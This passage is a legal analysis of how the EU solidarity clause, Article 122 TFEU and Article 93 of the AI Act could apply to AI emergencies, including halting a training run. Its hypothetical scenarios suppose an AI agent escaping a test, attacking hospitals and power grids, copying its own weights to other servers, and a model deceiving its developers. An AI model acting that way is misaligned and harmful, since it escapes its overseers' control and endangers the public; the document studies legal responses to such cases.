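In scenario C, the servers' location abroad does not prevent a member state from invoking the clause. Russo explains in the lecture slides *Solidarity among member States in EU Law* that the 2014 Decision focuses on a disaster's harmful effects, wherever the disaster began. If an AI system in Texas shut down hospitals in Belgium, Belgium could invoke the clause just as it could if the servers were in Antwerp. If the system were only a potential danger, Belgium would have the same difficulty with "may have" as Estonia.

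The 2014 Decision also forbids the EU to "encroach upon the rights of non-Member States" when it uses these arrangements. Under the clause, the EU could help Belgium's hospitals but would have no authority over the computers in Texas.

A disruption caused by Belgium's own halt order could still count as a disaster, as it could under the UCPM. But other governments could object that Belgium had not used all its existing means, because it could restore the service by withdrawing the order. Belgium would presumably answer that the system was too dangerous to switch back on. Belgium would still decide whether to invoke the clause.

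### An attack by people using AI

If terrorists used an AI system as a weapon, the EU's duty of prevention would apply. The 2014 Decision takes its definition of a terrorist attack from a 2002 law, which the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541 on combating terrorism* (2017) has since replaced. In the member states the directive binds, references to the old law now count as references to the new one. The directive does not bind Denmark. Ireland also stayed out when it was adopted, but the Law Reform Commission's *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) Act 2005* (2005), an updated text of the Irish statute, now includes the directive as a schedule.

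A terrorist offence has three elements. First, someone must intentionally commit, or threaten to commit, an act on a fixed list. The list includes extensive destruction of infrastructure, endangering life by cutting off water or power, and serious forms of hacking. Second, the act must be capable of seriously damaging a country or an international organisation. Third, the person must aim to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation to act or not act, or seriously destabilise a country's or international organisation's basic structures.

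If a group sent an AI agent to shut down hospitals until a government released its leader from prison, all three elements would be present, even if the agent chose the targets and wrote the malicious code itself. A gang that shut down the same hospitals just for ransom would probably lack a terrorist aim, although a prosecutor could argue otherwise if the gang demanded the money from the government.

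An attack by a foreign state is harder to classify. The directive does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict, or official military activities that other international law covers. The separate mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, applies to armed aggression against a member state. Martino notes that neither the Commission's draft nor the final Decision settled which clause applies to cyberattacks that do not clearly fit either.

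Terrorism law could matter even in scenario B. The directive's list includes developing biological weapons, so it could be a crime for a company's founders to train a model to help them design a pathogen and terrorise a population. The EU would then have a duty to help prevent the threat, though the 2014 Decision has no procedure for this. National police might be more useful. The directive requires member states to let their authorities freeze or confiscate, as appropriate, equipment intended for terrorist offences, which could include the company's chips.

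### Harm that nobody intended

If an AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a power grid by itself, this would probably not be terrorism, even if the agent had written a plan to intimidate the public. The directive covers offences by people and by legal entities such as companies, and an AI system is neither. It also requires the people involved to have acted intentionally in every element of the offence, although a court may infer intention from the facts.

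A prosecutor might argue that the company's managers knew the agent would probably escape and accepted the damage. Some national legal systems treat this as a form of intention. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the managers wanted to intimidate a population, compel a government or destabilise a country. Managers who recklessly ignored warnings to release a product sooner had none of these aims.

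The accident would therefore be a man-made disaster, and Article 222 would require the EU to assist. The treaty would not require the EU to prevent a second escape, even if the same company was about to restart the same test. If a terrorist group had released an identical agent and was preparing another attack, the EU would have to help prevent that attack.

In the first days, investigators may not know whether the cause was an accident or an attack. The affected government does not have to wait for them to find out, because hospital closures are a disaster whoever is responsible. If investigators later found that terrorists had released the agent, the EU's duty of prevention would apply from then on.

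## What must the EU and its members do once the solidarity clause is invoked?

When a government invokes the solidarity clause, the EU institutions must start on a fixed list of tasks. The other 26 governments must help, but each decides what help to give.

Article 222 uses the word "shall" for both the EU's duty and its members' duty, but the 2014 Decision covers only the EU's. No comparable law specifies what national governments must do for each other.

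### The EU's own duties

Suppose that in scenario A Slovenia invokes the clause after the rogue AI agent has closed its hospitals and damaged its power grid. In the 2014 Decision, the Council of the European Union gave EU bodies these tasks:

| Who | Task | What it could mean for Slovenia |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | Activate the IPCR and inform all member states | Ambassadors discuss Slovenia's needs |
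| Commission and High Representative | Identify every useful EU instrument and take the measures it allows | Generators from rescEU |
| Commission and High Representative | Identify suitable military capabilities, with the EU Military Staff | Army field hospitals and transport aircraft |
| Commission and High Representative | Propose using the resources of EU agencies | Analysts from ENISA |
| Commission and High Representative | Advise the Council whether existing instruments are enough | A warning that no EU body can stop the remaining copies of the agent |
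| ERCC | Act as the contact point at all hours | One place for national authorities to call |

Much of this would already be happening, because Slovenia must use the ordinary channels before it invokes the clause. The most useful addition could be the advice on whether existing instruments are enough, because ministers would learn early that the EU could replace Slovenia's generators but had no way to shut down servers elsewhere.

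Where appropriate, the Commission and the High Representative must also propose further measures, including requests for military help beyond normal civil protection and "exceptional measures not foreseen by existing instruments". A government that wanted an EU-wide halt order would probably quote that last phrase, but it covers only proposals. The Council would still have to adopt the measure, and some treaty article would have to allow it.

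It would be hard to base an order to a software company in another country on Article 222. The article lets the Council define the arrangements by which the EU carries out the clause, which means rules on how the EU helps Slovenia. If the Commission is unwilling to make a formal proposal, the Presidency cannot draft one itself, because the Decision preserves the Commission's right to propose laws.

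Invoking the clause brings no new money either. Under Article 10, the EU must pay for its response from existing programmes and within the year's agreed spending limits. A country that invoked the clause in November could draw only on what remained after that summer's wildfires. The EU Solidarity Fund is a separate programme that needs no invocation. It mainly covers natural disasters and, since 2020, public health emergencies, and an AI failure would be hard to fit into either category.

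The Decision also has "no defence implications". Soldiers could carry patients out of a hospital in Maribor, but a defence operation against whoever sent the agent would need a separate Council decision under the EU's foreign and security policy. Within a year of the invocation ending, the Council must review how the arrangements worked.

### The duties of national governments

When governments signed the Lisbon Treaty, they attached Declaration No 37, on Article 222. The declaration preserves each state's right "to choose the most appropriate means to comply with its own solidarity obligation". It cannot override the treaty, but judges can use it to interpret the text because all the governments accepted it when they signed. Kukavica (2026) argues in *The Constitutional Contours of EU Crisis Law* that national governments have a considerably less extensive duty than the EU, and that their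 discretion is "exceedingly broad".

If Slovenia asks for forty generators, Portugal may send ten engineers instead. Martino thinks governments can probably disregard the specifics of a request altogether.

The rules on police support show how little changes when the clause is invoked. A member state in a crisis can use a network called ATLAS to ask another for its special police units. The other government may accept, refuse or offer something different, and Martino concludes that it can still do so after the clause is invoked. The European Gendarmerie Force, which several member states run jointly outside the EU framework, deploys only if all its members agree. When the Council adopted the 2014 Decision, some critics feared that it would let the EU send such forces to suppress protests. Martino calls this fear of militarisation far-fetched because so much depends on each government's consent.

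Governments must also coordinate with each other in the Council. A minister would probably have to attend the meeting on Slovenia's request, but could do so without agreeing to anything.

### Is the duty legal or political?

Jacques Keller-Noellet, a researcher at the Egmont Institute in Brussels, had "no doubt" that the clause creates a legal obligation to help. His paper *The Solidarity Clause of the Lisbon Treaty* rejected a more modest reading of Article 222 as a "procedural facility" that only helps other EU instruments work better. That reading does not match the text, which requires the EU to mobilise everything it has. Myrdal and Rhinard likewise described the clause as one of the most explicit demands on EU members to help one another in a disaster.

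The duty may also be enforceable. The EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over Article 222, so the Commission or another member state could in theory sue a government that refused to help. Martino points out that, oddly, help that is voluntary under the UCPM could become enforceable once the affected country invokes the clause, and that country alone decides whether to do so.

The case for calling the duty mainly political depends more on how hard it would be to enforce in court than on the treaty's wording. Martino thinks a lawsuit very unlikely, since member states rarely sue each other, and Keller-Noellet calls the Court's role "quite theoretical". Nearly any government that was sued could also rely on Declaration 37 in its defence. A government that sent nothing and gave no reason would probably lose, but one that sent five technicians could reply that it had chosen its means, and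 the judges would have no standard for deciding that five was too few.

The duty is therefore legal but contains very little. A government must do something, and the law says almost nothing about what.

#### Two rulings on solidarity

The Court of Justice has never interpreted Article 222 in a dispute over an invocation, but it has ruled on solidarity in other fields. In September 2017, it dismissed challenges by Slovakia and Hungary to the Council's 2015 decision on relocating asylum seekers. The Court held that when an emergency hits one or more member states, all the others must, as a rule, share the burden, because the treaty makes solidarity a governing principle of asylum policy.

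The ruling strongly supports the view that solidarity can impose a burden on a reluctant government. But the Council already had a treaty power to adopt emergency measures on migration, and had used it to set a number of people for each country. Solidarity helped justify how the Council used that power. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Italy could have demanded relocations from Hungary if the Council had never acted.

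The 2021 ruling on the OPAL pipeline went further. OPAL carries gas from the Nord Stream 1 pipeline across Germany, and in 2016 the Commission allowed the Russian company Gazprom to use more of its capacity. Poland objected that gas would bypass the older routes through central Europe and leave its own supply less secure. Germany replied that energy solidarity was a "purely political notion", too abstract to bind anyone, as Courthouse News reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in its *Judgment in Case C-848/19 P Germany v Poland* (2021), holding that solidarity creates rights and obligations for both the EU and its member states. It upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision because the Commission had not examined the effect on Poland. *Solidarity in European Union Law and Its Application in the Energy Sector* treats the ruling as making energy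 solidarity a binding legal principle.

After OPAL, a government can no longer dismiss a treaty reference to solidarity as rhetoric. A vague reference to a "spirit of solidarity" in energy policy was sufficient grounds to annul a Commission decision, so the more explicit wording of Article 222 should have at least as much force.

But the Court required the Commission only to consider Poland's interests and balance them against others. The Commission could still have reached a decision Poland disliked. In scenario B, a similar duty might oblige the host government to weigh the danger to its neighbours before letting the training run continue, but the government could still let it continue.

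Even that may read too much into the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that energy solidarity includes preventive measures, and contrasted energy solidarity with Article 222, which covers attacks and disasters. A lawyer for the host would argue that the duty to prevent harm belongs to energy law and that the solidarity clause contains no equivalent duty for accidents.

The University of Antwerp's *Crisis as Legal Catalyst* (2026) argues that crises force institutions to settle who owes solidarity, what they owe and what purpose it serves. Gas disputes forced them to settle these questions for energy. Article 222 specifies who owes assistance, but no crisis has yet forced anyone to settle what they owe.

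### Could the duty require a government to halt an AI project?

In scenario A, some copies of the agent that attacked Slovenia's hospitals are running on servers in Austria. Slovenia asks the Austrian government to shut them down.

Slovenia could reasonably argue that other member states' duty to assist it extends to action on their own territory. Article 222 limits the EU's assistance to the affected state's territory, but the paragraph on member states' duties to each other does not repeat that limit. Switching off a server in Graz could help Slovenia more than sending a technician to Ljubljana. Slovenia could add that Declaration 37 refers to "appropriate" means, and that sending relief supplies is not appropriate while the source of the damage keeps running.

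Austria could answer that the declaration lets it choose the means. Article 222 also places the duty on Austria, not on the company that owns the servers, so Austrian officials would need a power in Austrian or EU law to order the shutdown, and they might not have one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and limits on those rights must have a basis in law. A general duty to help Slovenia would probably not be specific enough. Austria would want to stop the agent anyway, if only to protect its own hospitals, so the two governments would be more likely to argue about how quickly Austria should act than about whether it has a duty to.

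The duty to assist would matter in Scenario B, but it is much weaker there. Estonia, fearing for its power grid, would first have to invoke the clause before any harm had occurred, and it is doubtful whether it could. Even if it succeeded, a Finnish government that thought the model safe could fulfil its duty by offering Estonia engineers and spare transformers, and let the run continue. If the model were for the Finnish armed forces, Finland could also argue that the treaties leave national security to each member state.

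Estonia could not send its own people either. Martino accepts that one could read the clause as giving other states a right to intervene in a member state, but says necessity, proportionality and international law would still limit them. The treaty also makes assistance depend on a request from the receiving state.

There could be an exception. Suppose the Finnish government agreed that the model was about to disable Estonia's grid, had a law allowing it to stop the run, and accepted that nothing else would help. It would then have only one means to choose from, and refusing to use it would look like a breach. But a government that accepted all this would probably stop the run even without a treaty obligation.

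#### The Turów mine

One member state has obtained a court order to halt an activity in another, though not through the solidarity clause. The Czech government complained to the Commission in September 2020 that the Turów coal mine, just across the Polish border, was draining Czech groundwater, and that Poland had extended the mine's licence without a proper environmental assessment. It sued Poland in February 2021. On 21 May, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining immediately, before the Court had decided the case.

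Poland kept mining. In September 2021 the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, and the two governments settled the following February.

The case is encouraging for Estonia because the Court was willing to halt a large industrial project to protect a neighbour. But the Czech government could point to specific rules on environmental assessments, and Article 222 has no similarly specific rules for Estonia to use. The order also came about eight months after the first complaint, which is longer than many training runs last. The Court can move faster in an emergency, but it has no police to enforce an order at a data centre.

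### Why has no government invoked the clause?

No government appears to have invoked the solidarity clause by early December 2026. An invocation obliges the Presidency to activate the IPCR in full, and none of the activations on the Council's public list is known to have followed one.

Martino predicted this in 2016. A government already receiving help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) gains little from also invoking the solidarity clause. The only legal incentive is the possibility of going to court, which is of little use during an emergency.

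#### France in 2015

Three days after the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande turned to the mutual assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, instead of the solidarity clause. He did so even though the attacks seemed to be exactly what the solidarity clause's drafters had in mind. The mutual assistance clause obliges member states to give aid "by all the means in their power" to a member state that suffers armed aggression on its territory.

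Clingendael's *Possible situations in which Article 42(7) could be invoked* describes the French decision as both a political statement and a genuine call for help. France had troops deployed abroad and wanted some of them back. Within weeks, according to Parapolitika, most member states had increased their contributions to existing missions and operations, which freed French forces for duty at home and for the coalition against Islamic State. Germany, for example, sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the coalition. The kind of help France wanted explains much of why it chose Article 42(7) over Article 222, which centres on assistance inside the stricken country and whose 2014 Decision excludes defence.

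The procedure probably mattered as well. Under Article 222, Hollande would have had to state that the attacks clearly overwhelmed France, an awkward message for a president who was telling the country it was at war. The Council and the Commission would also have had a role in the response. Article 42(7) works between governments (Agosti, 2025), so France could negotiate with each partner separately.

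The mutual assistance clause is legally binding, but the Court of Justice has no jurisdiction to enforce it, as Kukavica notes. France chose this clause over the solidarity clause and still got substantial help within weeks, which suggests that political will matters far more than whether a court could intervene.

Article 42(7) would not suit most AI emergencies, because an escaped agent that nobody sent is not armed aggression. If a foreign state had used the agent as a weapon, the attacked country might invoke both it and the solidarity clause. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, accepts in *The EU's mutual assistance clause* that governments may use the two in parallel.

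#### COVID-19

The pandemic overwhelmed hospitals in several member states, and few would deny that it was a disaster. Yet nobody invoked the clause over it.

Invoking the clause would have changed little. The Presidency had already activated the IPCR in full, and Italy had asked for masks through the UCPM. The other governments had few masks to spare, and Declaration 37 would have let them send something else. The affected countries also needed money on a scale that Article 222 does not provide. The Council provided it under other parts of the treaties, chiefly Article 122 TFEU, which was the legal basis for a scheme to protect jobs and for part of the EU's recovery fund.

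#### Ceuta in 2026

On 30 and 31 July 2026, tens of thousands of people crossed from Morocco into the Spanish enclave of Ceuta. Martino had suggested ten years earlier that a sudden mass arrival might count as a man-made disaster, but Spain does not seem to have made this argument. Verfassungsblog's *Ceuta at the Fault Lines of European Solidarity* (2026) reviews the available legal tools, including special border procedures, EU agencies and the EU's migration crisis law, but does not mention Article 222.

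The politics may explain why. According to TEPSA's *EU solidarity is not dead* (2026), the leaders of 22 member states signed a public letter instead of offering help. The letter implied that Spain had brought the crisis on itself by legalising migrants already in the country. Spain regained control within days, largely through its own police and cooperation with Morocco. It then asked the Commission for emergency funding and received €114.7 million on 9 September, according to EMN Belgium.

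A country hit by its own AI company's product could meet the same reaction. Other governments would still have a legal duty to assist after an invocation, but they might say that the country had ignored the warnings or subsidised the company.

### Attempts to strengthen the clause

In 2024, the Commission asked Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, how the EU should prepare for major crises. In his report, *Safer Together*, Niinistö (2024) wrote that member states have "a legal and moral obligation" to support one another under the solidarity and mutual defence clauses, but that these commitments had not become a shared attitude to security. He found that the EU had no clear plan for armed aggression against a member and could not fully combine its resources in a crisis that cuts across sectors. According to PISM's *EU Unprepared for Crises*, he proposed making both clauses operational.

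The European Commission and the High Representative took up the idea in their Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, promising to "further operationalise" the two clauses, include both in regular EU-wide exercises, and make the solidarity clause simpler to activate by improving the IPCR. The exercises could help prepare for an AI emergency by showing officials in advance which countries have no law allowing them to stop a data centre. Improving the IPCR is less likely to make the clause easier to activate, because the conditions that make it a last resort are in the 2014 Decision and would still apply.

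The Commission has since acted on parts of the Niinistö report, as EU Law Live's *Civil and Military Preparedness in the EU* describes. But in 2026 most of the political attention went to mutual assistance against an attack. In May, the EU held a wargame on Article 42(7) about a lethal hybrid attack by a foreign power. The Egmont Institute's *This Means War! Operationalising Art. 42.7 TEU* (2026) concluded from the exercise that governments should keep that article for war. For problems that a dozen experts on hybrid threats can solve, it recommends other tools, including the solidarity clause (Article 222). On that view, Article 222 would be the natural choice for most AI emergencies.

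In April, President Nikos Christodoulides of Cyprus announced that the Commission would draft guidelines on how the EU should respond if a member invokes Article 42(7), according to The Brussels Times' *EU weighs 'step-in' plan if Member States attacked* (2026). No similar guidelines seem to be planned for Article 222.

Latvia's position in that debate is that the threatened country should "determine the type of assistance required", according to *EU leaders discuss mutual assistance pact amid NATO doubts* (Bayer and Gray, 2026). If governments extended this idea to the solidarity clause, it would change the clause a great deal, because Declaration 37 leaves the choice to the country that helps. Under Latvia's approach, Slovenia could name the shutdown of Austrian servers as the help it needed, and Austria would have to explain a refusal.

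The European Parliament proposed the most ambitious change in November 2023, when it called for EU treaty changes that would replace Article 122 with a new emergency clause in Article 222 and give Parliament full scrutiny of emergency measures. This could have put the duty of solidarity and a power to adopt emergency law in the same article. Parliament adopted the plan by only 291 votes to 274, and Kukavica reports that the Council ignored it. National leaders left treaty change out of their agenda for 2024 to 2029. Thirteen governments had already warned against hasty attempts to reopen the treaties, and every member state must ratify any such amendment.

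The Council could revise the 2014 Decision without amending the treaties. It would need a joint proposal from the Commission and the High Representative, and a qualified majority would be enough as long as the text had no defence implications. Ministers could delete the word "clearly" from the requirement that a crisis clearly overwhelm the country, or state that the EU's response may begin when a disaster is imminent. Either change would make it easier for Estonia to get help early. Finland's duties would stay the same, because the Decision governs only what the EU does.

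## Which EU acts could make a halt binding?

Under Recital 12 of the 2014 Decision on the solidarity clause, the response to a crisis can include new legal acts, but only as the treaties otherwise allow. A halt order drafted at an IPCR roundtable would therefore need either a treaty article that lets the Council adopt it or an existing law that lets someone issue it at once. The most promising treaty article is Article 122 TFEU, which gives the Council emergency powers over the economy. Among existing laws, Article 93 of the AI Act is the most relevant, because under it the Commission can have a model taken off the market.

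Other treaty routes are slow or easy to block. Article 114 TFEU, the general power to make single-market law, could support a rule on dangerous training runs. Parliament and the Council would both have to pass it, which usually takes more than a year and rarely less than a few months. The flexibility clause in Article 352 TFEU applies where no other article gives the EU a power it needs. Kukavica notes that it requires unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent, so the government hosting the training run in scenario B could veto its use. In scenario C, the EU could consider sanctions against the foreign developer, but any one government could veto those too.

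### How Article 122 works

Under the first paragraph of Article 122 TFEU, the Council may adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" in a spirit of solidarity between member states, for example when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The second paragraph allows EU financial assistance to a country in trouble because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. This assistance could help Slovenia pay for repairs in scenario A, but a halt order would have to rely on the first paragraph.

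The Commission proposes a measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority. If the training run in scenario B were in Finland, the Finnish government could not block a halt alone. It would need either twelve other governments of any size or allies that, together with Finland, represented more than 35% of the EU's population. The Commission could prevent a halt by declining to propose one.

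Parliament has no vote on measures under Article 122, and the treaty does not require anyone to inform it of those adopted under the first paragraph. Since July 2024, Parliament's rules have called on the Commission President to explain to its members any choice of Article 122 as a legal basis, according to *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025). Parliament's legal affairs committee then checks whether the choice was correct. If the committee thinks it was not, Parliament can ask the Court of Justice to annul the measure, but only after the Council has adopted it. Parliament's 2023 proposal to amend the treaties would have replaced Article 122.

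The Council has used Article 122 more often in recent years. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) counts five regulations between 2010 and 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. They cover subjects as different as pandemic unemployment, gas consumption and defence loans. Two of these regulations are especially useful for judging how a halt order might work.

### The 2022 gas regulation

In the summer of 2022, Russia was cutting gas deliveries to Europe, and governments feared winter shortages. The Commission proposed a gas-saving regulation on 20 July, and member states agreed on a compromise six days later, according to the Council of the European Union (2022). The Council adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2022) on 5 August. It entered into force on 9 August, twenty days after the proposal, when a six-week training run started on the day of the proposal would still have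 been under way.

The regulation set each country a target of using 15% less gas than its average over the previous five years. The target was voluntary at first, but the Council could make it compulsory by declaring a "Union alert", again by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission could propose an alert if voluntary savings were not enough to deal with the risk of a serious shortage. It also had to respond if five or more countries that had declared national alerts asked for one.

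The European Commission originally wanted the power to declare the alert itself. Its *Considerations on COM(2022)361* (2022) records that governments kept that power for the Council, and that the final recitals cite the "political nature" of a decision to impose cuts on everyone. Governments would probably want the same control over an AI halt.

The Council never declared an alert. The EU still reduced its gas use by 18%, or about 101 billion cubic metres, between August 2022 and December 2023, according to the Council. The threat of compulsory cuts may have encouraged governments to save gas, but very high prices and mild winters also reduced demand. The Council extended the regulation once, and it expired on 31 March 2024.

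A similar regulation for AI could begin with voluntary limits on the largest training runs and let the Council make them compulsory in an emergency. This would fit von der Leyen's preference for supporting the industry's own efforts to slow down. It would also save time in an emergency, because ministers would already have settled the legal text and would then need only one more vote.

The gas regulation placed its duties on governments. If the Council had declared an alert, Germany would have had to reduce its consumption, but German authorities would have decided which factories to cut off and under which national law. A regulation that required member states to stop dangerous training runs would also rely on national law, so authorities in a country without a suitable law might have no power to act. To avoid this, an AI regulation would have to prohibit the training directly.

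### Freezing Russia's reserves

The Council used Article 122 to impose a direct prohibition in December 2025. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets in 2022 through sanctions that all the member states had to renew every six months. Several governments worried that Hungary or Slovakia would refuse to renew them, or that the United States would seek control of the money in a peace deal. Euronews (2025) reported that ambassadors agreed on 11 December to use Article 122 instead. The Council adopted the regulation by written vote the next day, and it entered into force on 14 December.

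*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* bans any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets. The ban applies to anyone who holds them, above all Euroclear, a Belgian financial company. Holders must also report their holdings to the Commission and update the report every three months. These duties apply without any national legislation.

The Council had to explain why a measure about a war was a response to the economic situation. It reasoned that if Russia got the money back, Russia could pay for more fighting in Ukraine and more sabotage and cyberattacks in Europe. Those would raise public spending and cause disruption and uncertainty, leading to serious economic difficulties. Banning the transfers would prevent this.

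A government could similarly argue that the EU should ban the company in scenario B from finishing the training of a dangerous AI model, because the finished model might disable power grids, which would do severe economic damage. In both cases, the EU would be telling a private company not to do something because of harm that might follow.

The evidence would be very different, though. By 2025, Russia's war had been harming the EU economy for almost four years. The regulation cites growth in 2022 and 2023 that was 1.9 percentage points below forecast in the median member state, and more than €365 billion in national spending to soften energy prices. In scenario B, nobody has lost any money yet, so the Commission would have to rely on test results and expert forecasts, which the company would dispute.

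Kreilinger describes a statement in which Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly said that the decision should not become a model for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. A halt order would not necessarily concern foreign policy, but the statement suggests that some governments would be cautious about stretching Article 122 again.

### Does an AI emergency concern the "economic situation"?

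The wording of Article 122 favours a broad reading because it doesn't require a crisis. The Court of Justice also ruled in 1972 that the article's predecessor gave the Council wide discretion. One scholar cited by Mańko takes "economic situation" to mean one that is problematic "or risks becoming so", which would allow the Council to act before any damage occurs.

*EU Emergency*, by the Commission lawyers Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley, goes further. It gives their private view, which carries some weight because Calleja headed the Commission's Legal Service. As Mańko summarises it, a measure that is not economic in itself can still qualify if it has significant economic consequences. A halt order would easily meet that test, since it would idle an expensive data centre and perhaps cut off thousands of customers.

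But almost any large government measure would pass that test too. A curfew has significant economic consequences, but few people would call it economic policy. Article 122 is in the treaty's chapter on economic policy, and the Council's Legal Service has concluded that measures under it must be economic in nature. The Legal Service also thinks that the article's example of severe shortages indicates how serious the situation must be, that measures must be temporary, and that the Council may not use the article to get around the procedures meant for normal times.

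Parliament and the Council chose to exempt research and development from the AI Act, and opponents of a halt would object that an emergency ban on a training run overrides that choice without Parliament's consent. But a regulation under Article 122 does not rank below ordinary EU legislation, as Mańko explains, so a conflict with the AI Act would not by itself make the ban invalid. The Council would have to show that the emergency could not wait for an amendment to the Act.

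Critics of the Russian assets regulation have made a similar objection. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the regulation's main purpose is foreign policy and that adopting it by qualified majority violated the rule of conferral. A court that agreed would probably be just as sceptical of a safety measure presented as economic policy. According to Völkerrechtsblog, earlier case law also points to a narrow reading, and the economic situation must be one within the EU.

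Scenario A fits Article 122 well. If an AI agent has damaged power grids, the EU has severe difficulties in the supply of energy, which is the treaty's own example, and a ban on running the agent could plausibly end them. Scenario C also fits if the foreign system is causing damage in Europe, although the ban could cover only its supply and use in the EU. The case is much weaker in scenario B. It would be strongest if the company's own tests showed that the model could attack power grids or payment systems, and weakest if the main fear had no obvious economic aspect, such as a model deceiving its developers.

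A host government that wanted the model for its armed forces or intelligence services could also rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states. The Court of Justice does not let governments avoid EU law just by citing national security, but it might accept the argument for a model built under a defence contract.

#### Would a court stop it?

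Several cases about Article 122 are before the EU's courts:

- Parliament sued the Council in August 2025 over SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in defence loans. It supports the loans but disputes the legal basis, and has asked the judges to keep the scheme's effects in place, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Finabel (2026), which works on cooperation between European armies, calls this a test case for the outer limits of Article 122.
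- Russia's central bank has challenged the ban on moving its assets, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports.
- Hungary brought its own case against the same ban, which the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) put before ambassadors in April. Viktor Orbán's party lost power in an election that month, according to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, and the new government may not want to continue.
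- Energy companies have challenged a 2022 levy on unusually high profits. Courts in Italy, Belgium and Ireland sent their questions about it to the Court of Justice.

The levy case has gone best for the Council so far. In October 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, whose advice does not bind the judges, considered Article 122 a valid basis for the levy, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). He described the levy as an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure. He also found that it did not violate companies' property rights or freedom to do business, partly because it had a precise legal basis and applied only to exceptional profits.

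The opinion would help defend a halt order that was short, precise and limited to a particular danger. It would help less in showing that the order counts as economic, because the levy was a tax on energy profits during an energy crisis, and a halt order is less clearly economic than that.

If the Commission and a qualified majority of governments wanted a halt, it could last longer than the training run even if the Court later annulled it. A measure under Article 122 stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. Four years after the Council adopted the levy in October 2022, the Court had still not ruled on it. The developer could ask for an urgent suspension, but EU judges require serious and irreparable harm and seldom accept that purely financial losses qualify.

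National authorities would still have to enforce the regulation, so it would need to require member states to set penalties and name the officials in charge. In scenario A, it would give Austrian officials legal power they might otherwise lack over the copies of the agent running in Austria. In scenario B, everyone would depend on the Finnish authorities to carry out an order their government had voted against. Finland would be breaking EU law if it did nothing, but the Turów mine dispute showed that a government can defy an EU order for months.

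### Article 93 of the AI Act

The Commission can act against a general-purpose model without asking the Council or Parliament. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a model means keeping it from reaching the market, and a recall can include disabling it for customers who already have it. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026.

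The Commission can demand that a company reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Strangely, the article sets a looser condition for demanding a withdrawal, which is a harsher measure and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, since it would have to defend the withdrawal in court as proportionate.

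Suppose that in scenario C an American company's model is helping users attack European hospitals. The AI Office might first request documents, then ask for access to the model so that it or outside experts could test it. It could next discuss fixes with the company, and the Commission could make any promises the company offered legally binding. If the talks failed, the Commission would normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before demanding that it withdraw the model, but it can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases.

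The Commission decides whether to use Article 93, and ministers cannot order it to. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, can formally ask the Commission to use it where that would help the authority do its own job. A country worried after an IPCR roundtable could therefore make such a request through its regulator.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses a "request" under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy if the company ignored a clear demand. As adopted in 2024, the Act provides no daily penalties for continued refusal and no power to switch the model off, so a company that expected to earn tens of billions from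 the model might decide to pay the fine rather than comply.

The Commission does not appear to have made a demand under Article 93 so far. Its information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic belong to an earlier stage of the process. Nobody yet knows how quickly it could go from a first request to a model's withdrawal.

#### Does it reach a model in training?

The AI Act's research exemption applies until a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. Withdrawing or recalling a model that no customer has received also makes little sense. Article 93 therefore probably gives the Commission no power to stop the training of the new model in scenario B.

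If the company in scenario B were further training a model it already sold, the Commission could still argue that pausing the training was necessary to reduce the risk. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run and including later training by the same company. The company would answer that the research exemption still applied, and no court has decided the question.

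The Commission also has indirect influence over a new model, because it could warn the company that it would not let the finished model onto the European market without major changes. This might deter a company that needs European customers, but it would not deter one that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

Article 93 has limits even after a model has gone on sale. It applies to the provider, which cannot recall copies that others control. If the agent in scenario A had copied its weights to other people's servers, or if the provider had published them, those copies would keep running even if the provider fully obeyed the Commission. An American provider could also comply with a withdrawal demand by cutting off European customers while still running the model in Texas.

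### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

The EU's newest crisis law for the single market, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA), has almost the opposite purpose to a halt. As Kukavica explains, it is meant to keep the single market working in a crisis. Parliament and the Council passed it in 2024, after the border closures and export bans of the pandemic, and it has applied since 29 May 2026.

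IMERA has a vigilance mode, for monitoring supply chains when a crisis threatens, and an emergency mode, for a crisis that severely disrupts free movement or essential supplies. The Council can activate the emergency mode by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission, for up to six months, and can extend it. The Council does not appear to have used either mode as of early December 2026.

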